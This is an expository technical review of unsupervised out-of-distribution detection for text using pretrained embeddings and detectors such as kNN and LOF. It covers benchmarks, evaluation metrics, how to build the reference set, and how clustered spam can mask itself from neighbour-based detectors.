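# Detecting out-of-distribution text with pretrained embeddings: how unsupervised detectors and embedding models compare

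## The task, the two-step method and how success is measured

Out-of-distribution detection for text automatically identifies texts that do not resemble a given collection of normal ones. Companies and researchers use it to catch spam, phishing, abusive posts and requests that software cannot handle. In a common two-step method, a pretrained language model turns each text into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and a general-purpose algorithm, called the detector, measures how unusual those numbers are. Neither step needs examples of the unusual texts, which is useful because the texts most worth catching are often of a kind that nobody has collected.

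The task is to flag text that fits none of the existing categories. For example, customers of an online shop may have written to support for a year about late parcels, refunds and forgotten passwords before one reports that a charger from the shop has caught fire. A program that sorts mail by topic will put that message into one of the existing folders, probably refunds, even though none of them fits.

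### Out-of-distribution, anomalous and novel text

"Distribution" here means the statistical pattern behind the normal texts, which makes a message about a late parcel likely in this inbox and one about a fire very unlikely. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) defines a text x as out-of-distribution when p(x) < ε, where p is the probability density of normal text and ε is a cut-off. Nobody knows p for real messages, so a practical detector outputs a score instead, which is good enough if it ranks texts in roughly the same order as p would.

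A message can differ from normal messages in content or in form. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) use "semantic shift" for the appearance of new categories and "covariate shift" for a change in the inputs that leaves the categories the same. Text researchers often call the second kind "background shift". The message about the burning charger is a semantic shift, while a refund request in Portuguese or in legal prose is a covariate shift. The shop may want to be alerted only to the burning charger, but a set of normal messages contains no information about that preference.

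Yang and colleagues also separate five tasks whose names people often confuse. Anomaly detection treats all normal data as one class and looks for departures from it. Novelty detection is nearly the same task, but it treats the departures as useful new data. The shop would keep the messages about fires, open a new folder for them and teach the system to handle them. Open-set recognition also requires the system to sort familiar messages into the right folders, and out-of-distribution detection in the strict sense usually does too. Outlier detection has no separate training stage. The shop hands over its whole archive, odd messages included, and the system picks out the odd ones. A later survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024), keeps this scheme and sets outlier detection apart for the same reason.

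*Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) defines these terms differently, using horses as an example. If horses are normal, a zebra is an anomaly. A new breed of horse is a novelty, because it widens the range of normal horses, and an outlier is an improbable horse. An outlier in this sense belongs to the distribution of normal data, whereas for Yang and colleagues it may come from a different one. The density definition can cover both kinds of outlier, because a rare but legitimate text can also fall below ε. A customer's refund request written in verse is out-of-distribution by that definition, and whether flagging it is a mistake depends on what the shop wants to detect.

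Most of these distinctions disappear when the normal data has no category labels. *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Sun and Li, 2024) defines the problem separately with and without labels, and equates the version without labels with classical anomaly detection. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) does the same, and notes that language researchers had rarely studied that version. Without labels, "anomalous" and "out-of-distribution" both describe a text that does not resemble the reference set, the texts from which the detector learns what is normal.

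The benchmarks still differ in what their detectors learn from, which affects how to read their results. In *NLP-ADBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), each detector learns from normal texts only and then scores new ones. *TAD-Bench* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses all the available data, including anomalies, so its detectors have to cope with contamination, meaning unlabelled anomalies in the reference set.

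### Embed the text, then score the vector

A language model splits text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words, and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. A pooling rule such as averaging then combines these into a single vector for the whole text, called the embedding. Each model's embeddings have a fixed length, however long the text is. The base version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, produces 768 numbers, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large produces 3,072. The individual numbers rarely have a readable meaning, but texts with similar wording or meaning usually have embeddings that are close together, and the whole method depends on this tendency.

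Nearness can be measured with Euclidean distance or cosine distance. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two vectors, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between matching entries. Cosine similarity depends only on direction. Its formula is cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), where a·b is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖a‖ is the length of a. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, and cosine distance is 1 minus that value. The two distances can differ, as with the vectors (1, 0) and (3, 0), which have a cosine distance of 0 and a Euclidean distance of 2.

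Scaling every embedding to length 1 makes Euclidean distance and cosine similarity rank a text's neighbours in the same order, because ‖a − b‖² = 2(1 − cos(a, b)) for such vectors. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity in its detector.

The second step turns a text's position into an anomaly score, which is higher the less the text resembles the reference set. For a simple example, suppose each vector has two invented numbers instead of 3,072, and the score is the distance to the nearest reference text. The reference set holds a question about a parcel at (1, 0) and a refund request at (0.8, 0.6). A new complaint about a parcel is at (0.96, 0.28) and scores 0.28. The report of the fire is at (0, 1). Its nearest neighbour is the refund request, with a cosine similarity of 0.6, so it scores √0.8, or about 0.89. Real detectors are more refined, but many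 do little more than measure distance from the reference set.

The anomaly score of a text x is s(x) = g(f(x)), where the embedding model f maps the text to a vector and the detector g maps the vector to a score. The embedding model gets no further training. Only g learns from the reference set, using the vectors f(x₁), …, f(xₙ) of the n reference texts and no anomaly labels. The shop raises an alarm when s(x) exceeds a threshold, and choosing that threshold is a separate problem. Lang and colleagues use the same decomposition in different notation. Xiao and Fan (2025), in *Text-ADBench*, write pooling as its own step because they compare several pooling rules.

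A pipeline pairs one choice of f with one choice of g, so the number of possible pipelines grows quickly. Li and colleagues combine 2 embedding models with 8 detectors. Cao and colleagues use 8 of each, and Xiao and Fan try 33 embeddings (models with their pooling rules) with 10 detectors, which makes 330 pipelines for every dataset. Because the two steps are separate, the shop can store its embeddings once and try different detectors on them without embedding the texts again. However, if f gives two texts the same vector, no g can tell them apart. End-to-end methods avoid this limit by learning from the text itself, with no separate embedding step.

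### How success is measured

Even an unsupervised detector has to be evaluated with labels. Researchers score the texts in a test set whose anomalies are known, then check how highly the anomalies rank. Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of anomalies that score above the threshold. Precision is the share of texts above the threshold that are anomalies. The false positive rate is the share of normal texts that score above the threshold. All three change with the threshold, so the usual summary metrics either combine results across all thresholds or use one threshold chosen by a rule.

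AUROC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold falls. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal text, with ties counting half. For example, if two anomalies score 0.9 and 0.6 and four normal texts score 0.7, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, there are 2 × 4 = 8 pairs of an anomaly and a normal text. The anomaly at 0.9 scores higher than all four normal texts and the one at 0.6 scores higher than three, so AUROC is (4 + 3)/8 = 0.875.

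AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. It is commonly computed as average precision, the mean of the precision values at each anomaly's place in the ranking. The first anomaly is in first place, where precision is 1. The second is in third place, behind the normal text scored 0.7, so precision there is 2/3. Average precision is (1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83. Guessing would give about the share of anomalies in the test set, here 2/6 or 0.33.

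Making anomalies rarer can lower AUPRC without changing AUROC. If each normal message appeared ten times, there would be 2 anomalies among 40 normal texts. AUROC would stay at 0.875, but the second anomaly would rank twelfth, where precision is 2/12, and average precision would drop to 0.58. Xiao and Fan therefore recommend AUROC for roughly balanced classes and AUPRC where anomalies are rare and matter most. However, AUPRC values from different datasets are hard to compare because the score expected from guessing depends on the share of anomalies. In their test sets, that share ranges from 12% for newsgroup posts to 62.5% for film reviews, so an AUPRC of 0.6 would be excellent on the posts but no better than guessing on the reviews.

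The false positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95) is the share of normal texts the detector flags when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the anomalies. With only two anomalies, catching 95% means catching both, so the threshold must drop to 0.6. The normal text at 0.7 is then wrongly flagged, and the rate is 1 in 4, or 25%.

Papers define FPR95 in two ways that are easy to confuse. Ganguly and colleagues treat anomalies as the positive class, as above. Lang and colleagues describe the opposite convention, in which normal texts are the positive class, the threshold keeps 95% of them, and FPR95 is the share of anomalies that pass as normal. Hofmann and colleagues also set their threshold to keep 95% of normal texts. For the six messages, this means keeping all four normal ones, which also lets the anomaly at 0.6 pass, so FPR95 becomes 50% even though the scores are the same.

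| Measure, on the six messages | Anomalies as positive | Normal texts as positive | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| Average precision | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.33 or 0.67 |
| FPR95 | 25% | 50% | 95% |

AUROC is the same whichever class counts as positive, but the two versions of AUPRC can differ widely. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) used film reviews from IMDB as normal text and single sentences from another review collection as unfamiliar text. One nearest-neighbour detector reached an AUROC of 0.967. Its AUPRC was 0.999 with normal text as positive but 0.582 with unfamiliar text as positive, which is the relevant figure for someone who has to find the unfamiliar texts.

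An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector ranks the wrong way round. At 0.3, the normal text has the higher score in 70% of the pairs. A value of 0.48 on a small test set may be chance, and even on a large one it mainly shows that the scores carry almost no information. Values far below 0.5 suggest a systematic cause. On spam text messages, Li and colleagues report 0.375 with OpenAI embeddings and an isolation forest, a detector that splits the space at random. Xiao and Fan, also using spam text messages, find an average of 0.403 across their detectors with GloVe, an older set of word vectors. In these cases the spam must lie closer to what the detector treats as typical than many genuine messages do. One plausible reason is that spam is formulaic and so varies much less than private messages.

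Reversing the detector's scores would change 0.3 into 0.7, but an operator without labels would not know to do this. Reversing the scores to detect spam might also make the detector rank the next kind of anomaly backwards.

### Detectors that need a trained classifier

Older methods start from a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples. In the shop, this would be the program that sorts mail into folders. The classifier gives each message a probability for every folder, and these methods use the highest one, the maximum softmax probability, as a measure of confidence. They treat low confidence as a sign that the message is unfamiliar. But classifiers are often confident about inputs unlike anything in their training data, so the program may put the report of the fire in the refunds folder with a probability near 1.

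Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023), in *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, compared eight methods that can be added to a trained classifier. In the main experiment, they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, by training it further on labelled news headlines from seven categories. For headlines from categories outside the training data, maximum softmax probability reached an AUROC of 74.2%, and the distance to the nearest training embeddings reached 80.1%. For Twitter posts, the figures were 74.8% and 92.9%. The distance method came first on all eight test sets in the main experiment. It did not use the classifier's confidence, but the labels had shaped the embeddings it used, so the result does not settle whether labels are necessary.

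Uppaal and colleagues tested that in the same year using RoBERTa without fine-tuning. They used newsgroup posts as normal text and sentence pairs from a logic task as unfamiliar text. At the threshold that kept 95% of the normal texts, this model accepted none of the unfamiliar ones, while the best fine-tuned version accepted 24.8%. In their explanation, the pretrained model keeps each domain in one cluster, while fine-tuning splits the normal cluster into one piece per category, and unfamiliar texts end up in the gaps.

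The order reversed when normal and unfamiliar texts came from the same news source and differed only in category. Fine-tuning then raised the nearest-neighbour AUROC from 0.816 to 0.925 and cut the share of unfamiliar texts that went undetected from 84.5% to 46.5%. The shop's inbox looks more like this second experiment, because the fire report comes through the same form as everything else, from the same sort of customer and in the same sort of English. Du and colleagues reached a compatible result by mathematical analysis and on images. Labels improved AUROC by 12.3% where the unfamiliar data lay close to the normal data, and by 6.06% where they lay far away. Doing without labels therefore weakens detection most when the anomaly closely resembles normal text.

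Large language models have since weakened the case for starting from a classifier. Hofmann and colleagues point out that many older methods require one, which a model that generates text does not have. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) tested LLaMA models of 7 to 65 billion parameters and found that a simple detector using cosine distance beat the others. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, avoid the need for a classifier by comparing the probability that a fine-tuned model assigns to a text with the probability that its pretrained original assigns.

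Ganguly and colleagues returned to using embeddings without labels and applied them to chatbot safety. Their method compares each text with a reference set of harmless chatbot instructions and treats anything far from that set as potentially harmful. On OffensEval, a collection of offensive tweets, it flagged 2.0% of safe texts while catching 95% of harmful ones. The best existing method they tried flagged 75.2% of safe texts at the same detection rate. Part of the separation between safe and harmful texts probably comes from their form rather than their harmfulness, since the safe texts were instructions and the harmful ones were tweets.

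Another option is to ask a language model directly instead of computing a score. Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, used CLINC150, a collection much like the support inbox, with user requests in 150 categories plus 1,000 test requests that fit none of them. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, the list of categories and allowed it to answer "out of scope". It caught 85.6% of the requests that fit no category. A fine-tuned RoBERTa caught 58.1%, although its training data included labelled out-of-scope requests. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026) argues that treating unfamiliar requests as one more category, as was done here, hardly separates them from known ones.

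The gap in recall overstates the language model's lead. Rodrigues and Vas also report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and their figures imply that about 84% of the language model's alarms were correct, compared with about 98% of RoBERTa's. The two systems balanced misses against false alarms differently, and a lower threshold for RoBERTa might have narrowed the gap in recall.

In a second, more convincing experiment, RoBERTa was trained on half of the categories and tested on the other half. It scored 0%, because a classifier cannot output a label it never learned. The language model, with the new categories listed in its prompt, scored 93.9%, but it was slower, taking a median of 981 milliseconds per request compared with 2.4 for RoBERTa.

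## Assembling the reference set of normal text

The detector learns what is normal only from the reference set. It gives a high anomaly score to harmless text that resembles nothing in the set and a low score to unwanted text that resembles several members. The builder therefore has to decide which texts belong in the set, how many to collect, how to clean them and how to handle any anomalies already among them.

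### Which texts count as normal

Benchmark builders usually take a collection already sorted into categories and label some categories normal and others anomalous. Xiao and Fan treat positive film reviews as normal and negative ones as anomalous. For emails from the energy company Enron, they treat mail from the two busiest accounts as normal and mail from accounts with a single email as anomalous. Li and colleagues treat stories about business, sport and technology as normal and world news as anomalous. These texts are anomalous only relative to the reference set, and swapping the categories would give an equally valid task.

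The choice of normal class can change how hard anomalies are to detect. Xiao and Fan built five tasks from DBpedia14, a collection of encyclopedia entries. Each task uses 20,000 reference texts from a different normal class and draws its anomalies from four other classes. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, the average AUROC across their ten detectors ranged from 0.880 to 0.942, depending on which class was normal.

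The online shop has no such categories, so it would choose its reference messages by source and date. If they all come from June, the first message about a Christmas delivery in November will look anomalous. Small groups of legitimate customers face a similar problem. Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024), in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, simulated two groups of 1,000 records with equal shares of true outliers, then distorted the data, for example by deleting part of one group. All four detectors they tested treated the groups unfairly under some of the distortions, though not always the same ones. Their records were numbers rather than texts, but a shop with only a handful of Portuguese messages in its reference set should expect false alarms on Portuguese mail. It can deliberately collect more Portuguese messages instead of sampling the archive at random.

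### How many texts are needed

Xiao and Fan use between 3,000 and 28,918 reference texts per task. The reference sets of Li and colleagues range from about 1,200 BBC articles to about 245,000 short texts expressing emotions. More reference text does not guarantee a better result. Li and colleagues' best pipeline reached an AUROC of 0.973 on the BBC articles, compared with 0.737 on film reviews, where the reference set was more than ten times as large. These benchmarks differ in subject as well as size, so the results cannot establish a minimum size for the reference set.

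The rarest legitimate topic that the detector should accept sets a rough minimum size for the reference set. If a topic makes up a share p of normal messages, the chance that n randomly chosen messages include none on that topic is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a topic found in one message in a thousand, that chance is 37% with 1,000 messages and 5% with 3,000.

One example may not be enough, because a k-nearest-neighbours (kNN) detector scores a text by its distance to the kth closest reference text. Xiao and Fan set k to 3, so a question about gift cards would need three similar questions in the reference set to get a low score. The chance of having fewer than three is 42% with 3,000 messages and 0.3% with 10,000.

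### Cleaning and removing duplicates

Li and colleagues removed web addresses, HTML tags and unnecessary special characters from all their texts, and kept capital letters and common words. This made some texts identical, so they deleted the duplicates. Cao and colleagues did no cleaning of their own because they thought any symbol might help to reveal an anomaly. This is a reasonable concern for spam. They list web addresses, phone numbers, odd spacing and heavy punctuation among its typical features, so deleting links removes some of the evidence.

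Duplicates matter most when the reference set may contain anomalies. If the shop's archive contains fifty copies of a scam message, each copy has a neighbour at distance zero, so a kNN detector scores it as normal. Deleting exact copies leaves one scam message, whose nearest neighbour is a genuine message. Duplicates also distort an evaluation if the same normal text appears in both the reference set and the test set, because the detector is then tested on text it was given as reference.

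Exact matching misses scams that differ only in a link or a name. Stripping out the links makes more of these copies identical, but removes a useful signal from the embedding. The shop could use the stripped versions only to find duplicates, then embed the original text of the messages it keeps. It should apply the same cleaning to new messages as to the reference set before embedding them, or the difference in cleaning will make the new messages look unlike the reference set.

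The two benchmarks use the same collection of SMS messages, but Li and colleagues have 4,518 genuine messages and Cao and colleagues have 4,825, probably because of deduplication. It is unclear how much the cleaning helped or hurt, because the two groups also trained their detectors differently.

### Normal text only, or one mixed collection

Building a reference set that contains only normal text requires a source known to be clean or someone to check the texts, whereas a mixed collection, such as the shop's whole archive, can be used unchecked. Cao and colleagues argue that learning from only normal text is closer to novelty detection, and that real reference sets often contain unnoticed anomalies. They therefore built TAD-Bench from mixed collections, keeping only enough anomalies to make up about 3% of each.

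| Collection | Normal texts | Anomalies | Share of anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email spam | 3,432 | 146 | 4.1% |
| SMS spam | 4,825 | 144 | 2.9% |
| False claims about COVID-19 | 1,120 | 53 | 4.5% |
| LIAR2, false political and other statements | 2,068 | 62 | 2.9% |
| Hate speech on Twitter | 4,163 | 124 | 2.9% |
| OLID, offensive tweets | 620 | 21 | 3.3% |

The eight embedding models are BERT, the small model MiniLM, stella, three OpenAI models (text-embedding-ada-002, text-embedding-3-small and text-embedding-3-large), and the text generators Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. For Llama and Qwen, Cao and colleagues averaged the token vectors and truncated texts at 512 tokens.

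The eight detectors come from PyOD, a Python library. Three depend on a text's neighbours, namely kNN, local outlier factor (LOF) and INNE. LOF compares the density around a text with the density around its neighbours, and INNE draws spheres sized by nearest-neighbour distances. ECOD, HBOS and COPOD mainly look for extreme or rare values among the individual numbers in the embedding. The other two are the isolation forest and the one-class support vector machine (OCSVM), which learns a boundary around the bulk of the data. Cao and colleagues ran each experiment five times with default settings and reported the average AUROC. In an appendix, they repeat the evaluation after a search over settings.

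The main results table has wrong averages for two detectors, COPOD and HBOS. With text-embedding-3-large, COPOD's six scores add up to 4.034, so their average is 0.672, which is the figure in the appendix. The main table has 0.576, which is 4.034 divided by seven. COPOD's averages contain this error with all eight embedding models, and HBOS has the same problem. The following table shows the recomputed averages.

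| Detector | 3-large, default, as printed | 3-large, default, recomputed | ada-002, default, recomputed | ada-002, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPOD | 0.576 | 0.672 | 0.716 | 0.716 |
| ECOD | 0.671 | 0.671 | 0.719 | 0.719 |
| HBOS | 0.573 | 0.669 | 0.721 | 0.725 |
| OCSVM | 0.663 | 0.663 | 0.712 | 0.580 |
| INNE | 0.662 | 0.662 | 0.706 | 0.752 |
| kNN | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.679 | 0.694 |
| Isolation forest | 0.627 | 0.627 | 0.660 | 0.668 |
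| LOF | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.557 | 0.586 |

With text-embedding-3-large, the correction moves COPOD from sixth place to first and HBOS from seventh to third. But the top five detectors are only 0.011 apart, so their order means little. Their scores are also imprecise, since an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.06 when there are only 21 anomalies, as in OLID.

In the ada-002 columns, tuning helped INNE most, raising its average to 0.752. COPOD and ECOD have no settings to tune. OCSVM got much worse, probably because the search tried four values of one setting and left out the default. The tuned results for Qwen contain another error, since their hate speech column repeats the figures for Llama. The tuned figures are also optimistic for a practical system, because choosing settings by AUROC requires labels.

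Cao and colleagues rank the detectors by their average place across the six collections, using the OpenAI embeddings. They recommend kNN, INNE and ECOD, and place LOF, COPOD and the isolation forest lower. These averages don't show how differently the detectors rank on the spam collections and the rest. With text-embedding-3-large and default settings, kNN comes first on all four non-spam collections, but sixth of eight on email spam, ahead of only INNE and LOF, and last on SMS spam. COPOD, HBOS and ECOD take the top three places on both spam collections.

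### The same email spam with and without contamination

Cao and colleagues took their email collection, already cleaned, from Li and colleagues, so the two benchmarks have the same number of genuine emails as each other and the same number of spam emails. But LOF on text-embedding-3-large had an AUROC of 0.405, worse than guessing, when the reference set included spam, and 0.926 when it contained only genuine emails.

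Contamination is not the only difference between the two experiments:

- Li and colleagues used 70% of the genuine mail, about 2,400 emails, as the reference set. They tested on the remaining 1,030 or so and all 146 spam emails. Cao and colleagues describe no such split, and their detectors work on the whole collection of 3,578.
- The two groups chose default settings separately, so details such as LOF's neighbour count may differ.
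- Li and colleagues averaged three runs and Cao and colleagues averaged five.

Spam makes up about 12% of the test set in one experiment and 4% in the other, but AUROC does not depend on that share. The benchmarks preprocess this collection the same way, although they preprocess others differently.

Other pipelines that both groups tested on these emails help to separate the possible causes.

| Pipeline | Spam in the reference set | Genuine mail only |
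|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-large with LOF | 0.405 (0.501 tuned) | 0.926 |
| text-embedding-3-large with ECOD | 0.949 | 0.926 |
| text-embedding-3-large with isolation forest | 0.900 (0.914 tuned) | 0.694 |
| BERT with LOF | 0.701 (tuned) | 0.748 |
| BERT with ECOD | 0.731 | 0.705 |

ECOD hardly changes, which suggests that LOF's collapse has something to do with how LOF works. The isolation forest does better with spam in the reference set. This may be because its random splits can then separate the spam from the genuine mail, but it may also come from different settings. The comparison therefore can't show that contamination accounts for LOF's whole gap of 0.52.

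The 0.926 figure also needs checking, because Li and colleagues report exactly 0.9263 for both LOF and ECOD, which could be a copying error. A high AUROC for LOF is still plausible, since they report an AUPRC of 0.597 for it and random guessing would give about 0.12. The low figure does not look like a fluke, because LOF also scored between 0.38 and 0.40 on this collection in TAD-Bench with stella and the other two OpenAI models.

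### How clustered anomalies hide each other

The likely cause is that spam emails resemble each other, though neither benchmark tested this directly. When the reference set includes spam, a spam email's nearest neighbours are mostly other spam emails. LOF compares the density of points around an email with the density around its neighbours. Here the two are similar, so the spam email gets a low score. When the reference set contains only genuine mail, the spam email's nearest neighbours are genuine emails, which are far from it but close to each other, so its score is high.

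Cao and colleagues' two-dimensional plots of their embeddings provide some evidence for this. Spam tends to form compact clusters in the email and SMS collections, while the anomalies in the other four collections are more scattered. They also find that BERT mixes spam with normal messages more than most of the other models do. That would explain why LOF's gap is so small with BERT, since the spam forms less of a separate cluster in which it could escape detection.

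Ding and colleagues call this effect masking. On SMS spam it is even more severe for kNN, which scored 0.170 with text-embedding-3-large. One would expect this if spam varies less than private messages do.

A small example shows how the neighbour count matters. Suppose the shop's archive contains five slightly reworded copies of a scam, each 0.1 away from the other four and 0.9 away from the nearest genuine message. A typical genuine message has four neighbours within 0.4 and a fifth at 0.5.

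| Neighbour count k | Score of a scam message | Score of a genuine message |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

With k = 4, all the neighbours that count are other copies of the scam, so the ranking is reversed. With k = 5, the fifth neighbour is outside the cluster, and the scam gets the higher score. If the reference set contained no scams, the scam's score would be 0.9 even with k = 1. In general, the members of a tight cluster of m anomalies can go undetected whenever k is smaller than m.

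The 144 spam messages in the SMS collection could therefore require a k of up to 144. The k needed is probably lower, because the spam likely comes from several campaigns. Tuning did not help kNN here, and its score with text-embedding-3-large stayed at 0.170. For LOF, Cao and colleagues tried neighbour counts only up to 40.

LOF can fail even when the outliers form a loose cluster, as email spam shows. With spam in the reference set and the same embedding, kNN scored 0.829 on email while LOF scored 0.405. This may be because the spam emails are each other's neighbours but are further apart than genuine emails. kNN would then detect the spam because the distance to its neighbours is large. LOF compares that distance with the neighbours' own distances, which are equally large, so it would not detect the spam. Using a neighbour count larger than the cluster could help LOF here too, because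 some of the neighbours would then have to be genuine emails.

A large k can also flag legitimate topics that form small clusters, because distance alone cannot distinguish them from small unwanted clusters. With k = 150, the shop would catch a campaign of 144 scam messages, but it would also flag questions about gift cards if the archive contained only 60 of them.

Some detectors score clusters as well as single points. *McCatch* (2024) looks for small clusters of outliers, such as fake product reviews by bots. It plots each item's distance to its nearest neighbour against the distance from its group to the nearest item outside. In the shop example, the scam messages have a small individual distance of 0.1 but a large group distance of 0.9. *Hierarchical Reference Sets for Robust Unsupervised Detection of Scattered and Clustered Outliers* (2026) also combines two scores. One measures how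 much sparser a point's surroundings are than the densest part of its small group, and the other how isolated the group is. The second score is needed because a point in the middle of an anomalous cluster looks normal within its group.

Grouping points before measuring distances can also hide anomalies. *Anomaly Detection in High Dimensional Data* (2019) describes an earlier method that was meant to merge each tiny cluster into one point. On one test set, it instead split a cluster of five anomalies into three groups so close together that none looked isolated, and it missed all five. The paper's own algorithm skips the grouping step and used k = 10, twice the size of the cluster.

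### Checking for contamination

For detectors that use neighbours, the number of similar anomalies matters more than their share of the reference set. A campaign of 200 scam messages makes up only 0.1% of an archive of 200,000, but any detector that compares each message with fewer than 200 neighbours can still miss it.

This limits what the shop can learn from a spot check. If it reads 300 randomly chosen messages and finds no anomalies, the true share is probably below 1%, because at 1% a sample that size would contain no anomalies only about 5% of the time. But an archive of 200,000 messages could then still hold almost 2,000 anomalies. A better way to find campaigns would be to search the archive for large groups of near-identical messages and read one from each, though this would also turn up harmless templates that the shop wants to keep.

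The reference set can also be cleaned automatically. In *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026) train an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress its input and then rebuild it. Early in training, they track the cosine similarity between each item and its rebuilt version. They delete every item whose similarities follow an uncommon pattern, then train the real detector on the rest. The method doesn't require the share of anomalies in advance, and they report improvements across several types of detector.

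The cleaning assumes that anomalies occupy sparse regions, which may not hold for spam. Hundreds of near-identical messages could follow nearly the same pattern during training, form a dense region of their own, and survive the cleaning. Removing near-duplicates first would reduce that risk. The shop would also have to check the deleted messages, because rare legitimate requests can land in sparse regions too, and deleting them would cause false alarms later.

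## Scoring by distance, density and isolation

Once the shop has embedded its reference messages, it needs a detector that turns the position of a new message into an anomaly score. Researchers designed most of these detectors for tables of measurements, not text. Some measure the distance to other points, while others compare densities, count the random splits needed to isolate a point, check for extreme values or draw a boundary around the normal data. The choice matters because two reasonable detectors can rank the same two messages in opposite orders.

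Suppose an embedding had one number instead of 3,072, and the reference set held eight messages. Four are password resets, at 0, 1, 2 and 3, which lie close together because their wording hardly varies. The other four are refund requests, at 10, 14, 18 and 22, which are further apart because customers word them in many different ways. Two new messages arrive. The one at 5 somewhat resembles a password reset, as a phishing message might. The one at 26 is a refund request in unusual wording.

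### k-nearest neighbours

With k = 2, a kNN detector scores each message by the distance to its second-nearest reference message. The possible phishing message, at 5, has its nearest neighbours at 3 and 2, so it scores 3. The refund request, at 26, has its nearest neighbours at 22 and 18, so it scores 8. By this measure, the refund request is much stranger than the possible phishing message.

The ranking follows from kNN's main assumption, that a given distance is equally strange everywhere. That assumption fails here because refund requests vary more than password resets. If the shop scores its reference messages against each other, the password resets get 1 or 2 and the refund requests get between 4 and 8. A threshold low enough to catch the message at 5 would also flag messages like every refund request in the set.

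The main setting is k. With a larger k, the detector finds larger clusters of anomalies but also flags small legitimate topics. Some versions average the k distances instead of using only the largest, which makes the score depend less on a single neighbour. In the example, the averages are 2.5 and 6, so the order stays the same.

kNN needs no training, but it has to keep the whole reference set. For 10,000 messages with 3,072 numbers each, that takes about 123 megabytes at four bytes per number. Scoring a new message takes about 31 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer finishes in a fraction of a second. The usual worry about kNN on embeddings, which Cao and colleagues also raise, is that distances lose contrast when there are many coordinates.

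### Local outlier factor

LOF scores how unusual a point is compared with the points near it. In *LOF*, Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues (2000) tested it on 375 players from a season of Germany's top football league, using games played, goals per game and position. The goalkeeper Hans-Jörg Butt, who scored seven goals in 34 games, ranked third among the outliers. He was the only goalkeeper who scored, although seven goals would be unremarkable for a forward.

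The calculation has four steps:

1. The k-distance of a point is the distance to its kth nearest neighbour.
2. The reachability distance from p to a neighbour o is the larger of two numbers, the k-distance of o and the actual distance between p and o. This gives all points very close to o the same distance, which smooths out random variation.
3. The local density of p is 1 divided by the average reachability distance from p to its k nearest neighbours.
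4. The local outlier factor of p is the average density of its neighbours divided by the density of p.

For the two new messages and k = 2, this gives:

| | Message at 5 | Message at 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Two nearest neighbours | 3 and 2 | 22 and 18 |
| Actual distances | 2 and 3 | 4 and 8 |
| k-distances of the neighbours | 2 and 1 | 8 and 4 |
| Reachability distances | 2 and 3 | 8 and 8 |
| Local density | 1/2.5 = 0.40 | 1/8 = 0.125 |
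| Density of each neighbour | 1/1.5 = 0.67 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| Local outlier factor | 1.67 | 1.33 |

The neighbours' densities are calculated the same way. For example, the point at 3 has neighbours at 2 and 1, with reachability distances of 1 and 2, so its density is 1/1.5.

LOF reverses kNN's order. The message at 5 lies in a region 1.67 times as sparse as that of its neighbours, and the message at 26 in one only 1.33 times as sparse. A shop worried about phishing would prefer this ranking. Breunig and colleagues prove that the factor is close to 1 for points deep inside a cluster of even density, whether the cluster is tight or loose. LOF therefore assumes that a normal text has about as much space around it as its neighbours do.

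The main setting is again k. Breunig and colleagues recommend at least 10, because with fewer neighbours even uniformly scattered points can get factors well above 1. Values from 10 to 20 worked on most of their data. They also suggest computing the factor for a range of k and keeping the highest result for each point. The largest k should be the size of the largest group that the user would still consider outliers. Xiao and Fan use a single value, 30.

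One of their artificial datasets, with groups of 10, 35 and 500 points, shows that nearby clusters can keep each other from looking anomalous. The group of 35 starts to look anomalous only when k reaches 45, because at smaller values the extra neighbours come from the group of 10. Two scam campaigns with similar wording could go undetected in the same way, so k may have to match their combined size.

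Near-identical texts cause a different failure. Suppose the shop's reference set contains hundreds of automatic order confirmations that differ only in the order number and lie 0.01 apart. A customer's reply that quotes the confirmation lies 0.1 away from them. Its factor is about 0.1/0.01 = 10, which is very high for a harmless message. kNN would give it a low score. If a point has at least k exact copies, its density is infinite and its factor is undefined. Breunig and colleagues suggest counting only neighbours at distinct positions, but this would not help with near-duplicates.

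LOF can also give low scores in nearly empty regions. In *LUNAR*, Goodge, Hooi and colleagues (2021) drew 1,000 points from four clusters and scattered 15 more at random. With a small k, LOF treated the empty middle as normal because it compared the few sparse points there only with each other. With a large k, it treated the smallest cluster as anomalous because it had fewer than k members.

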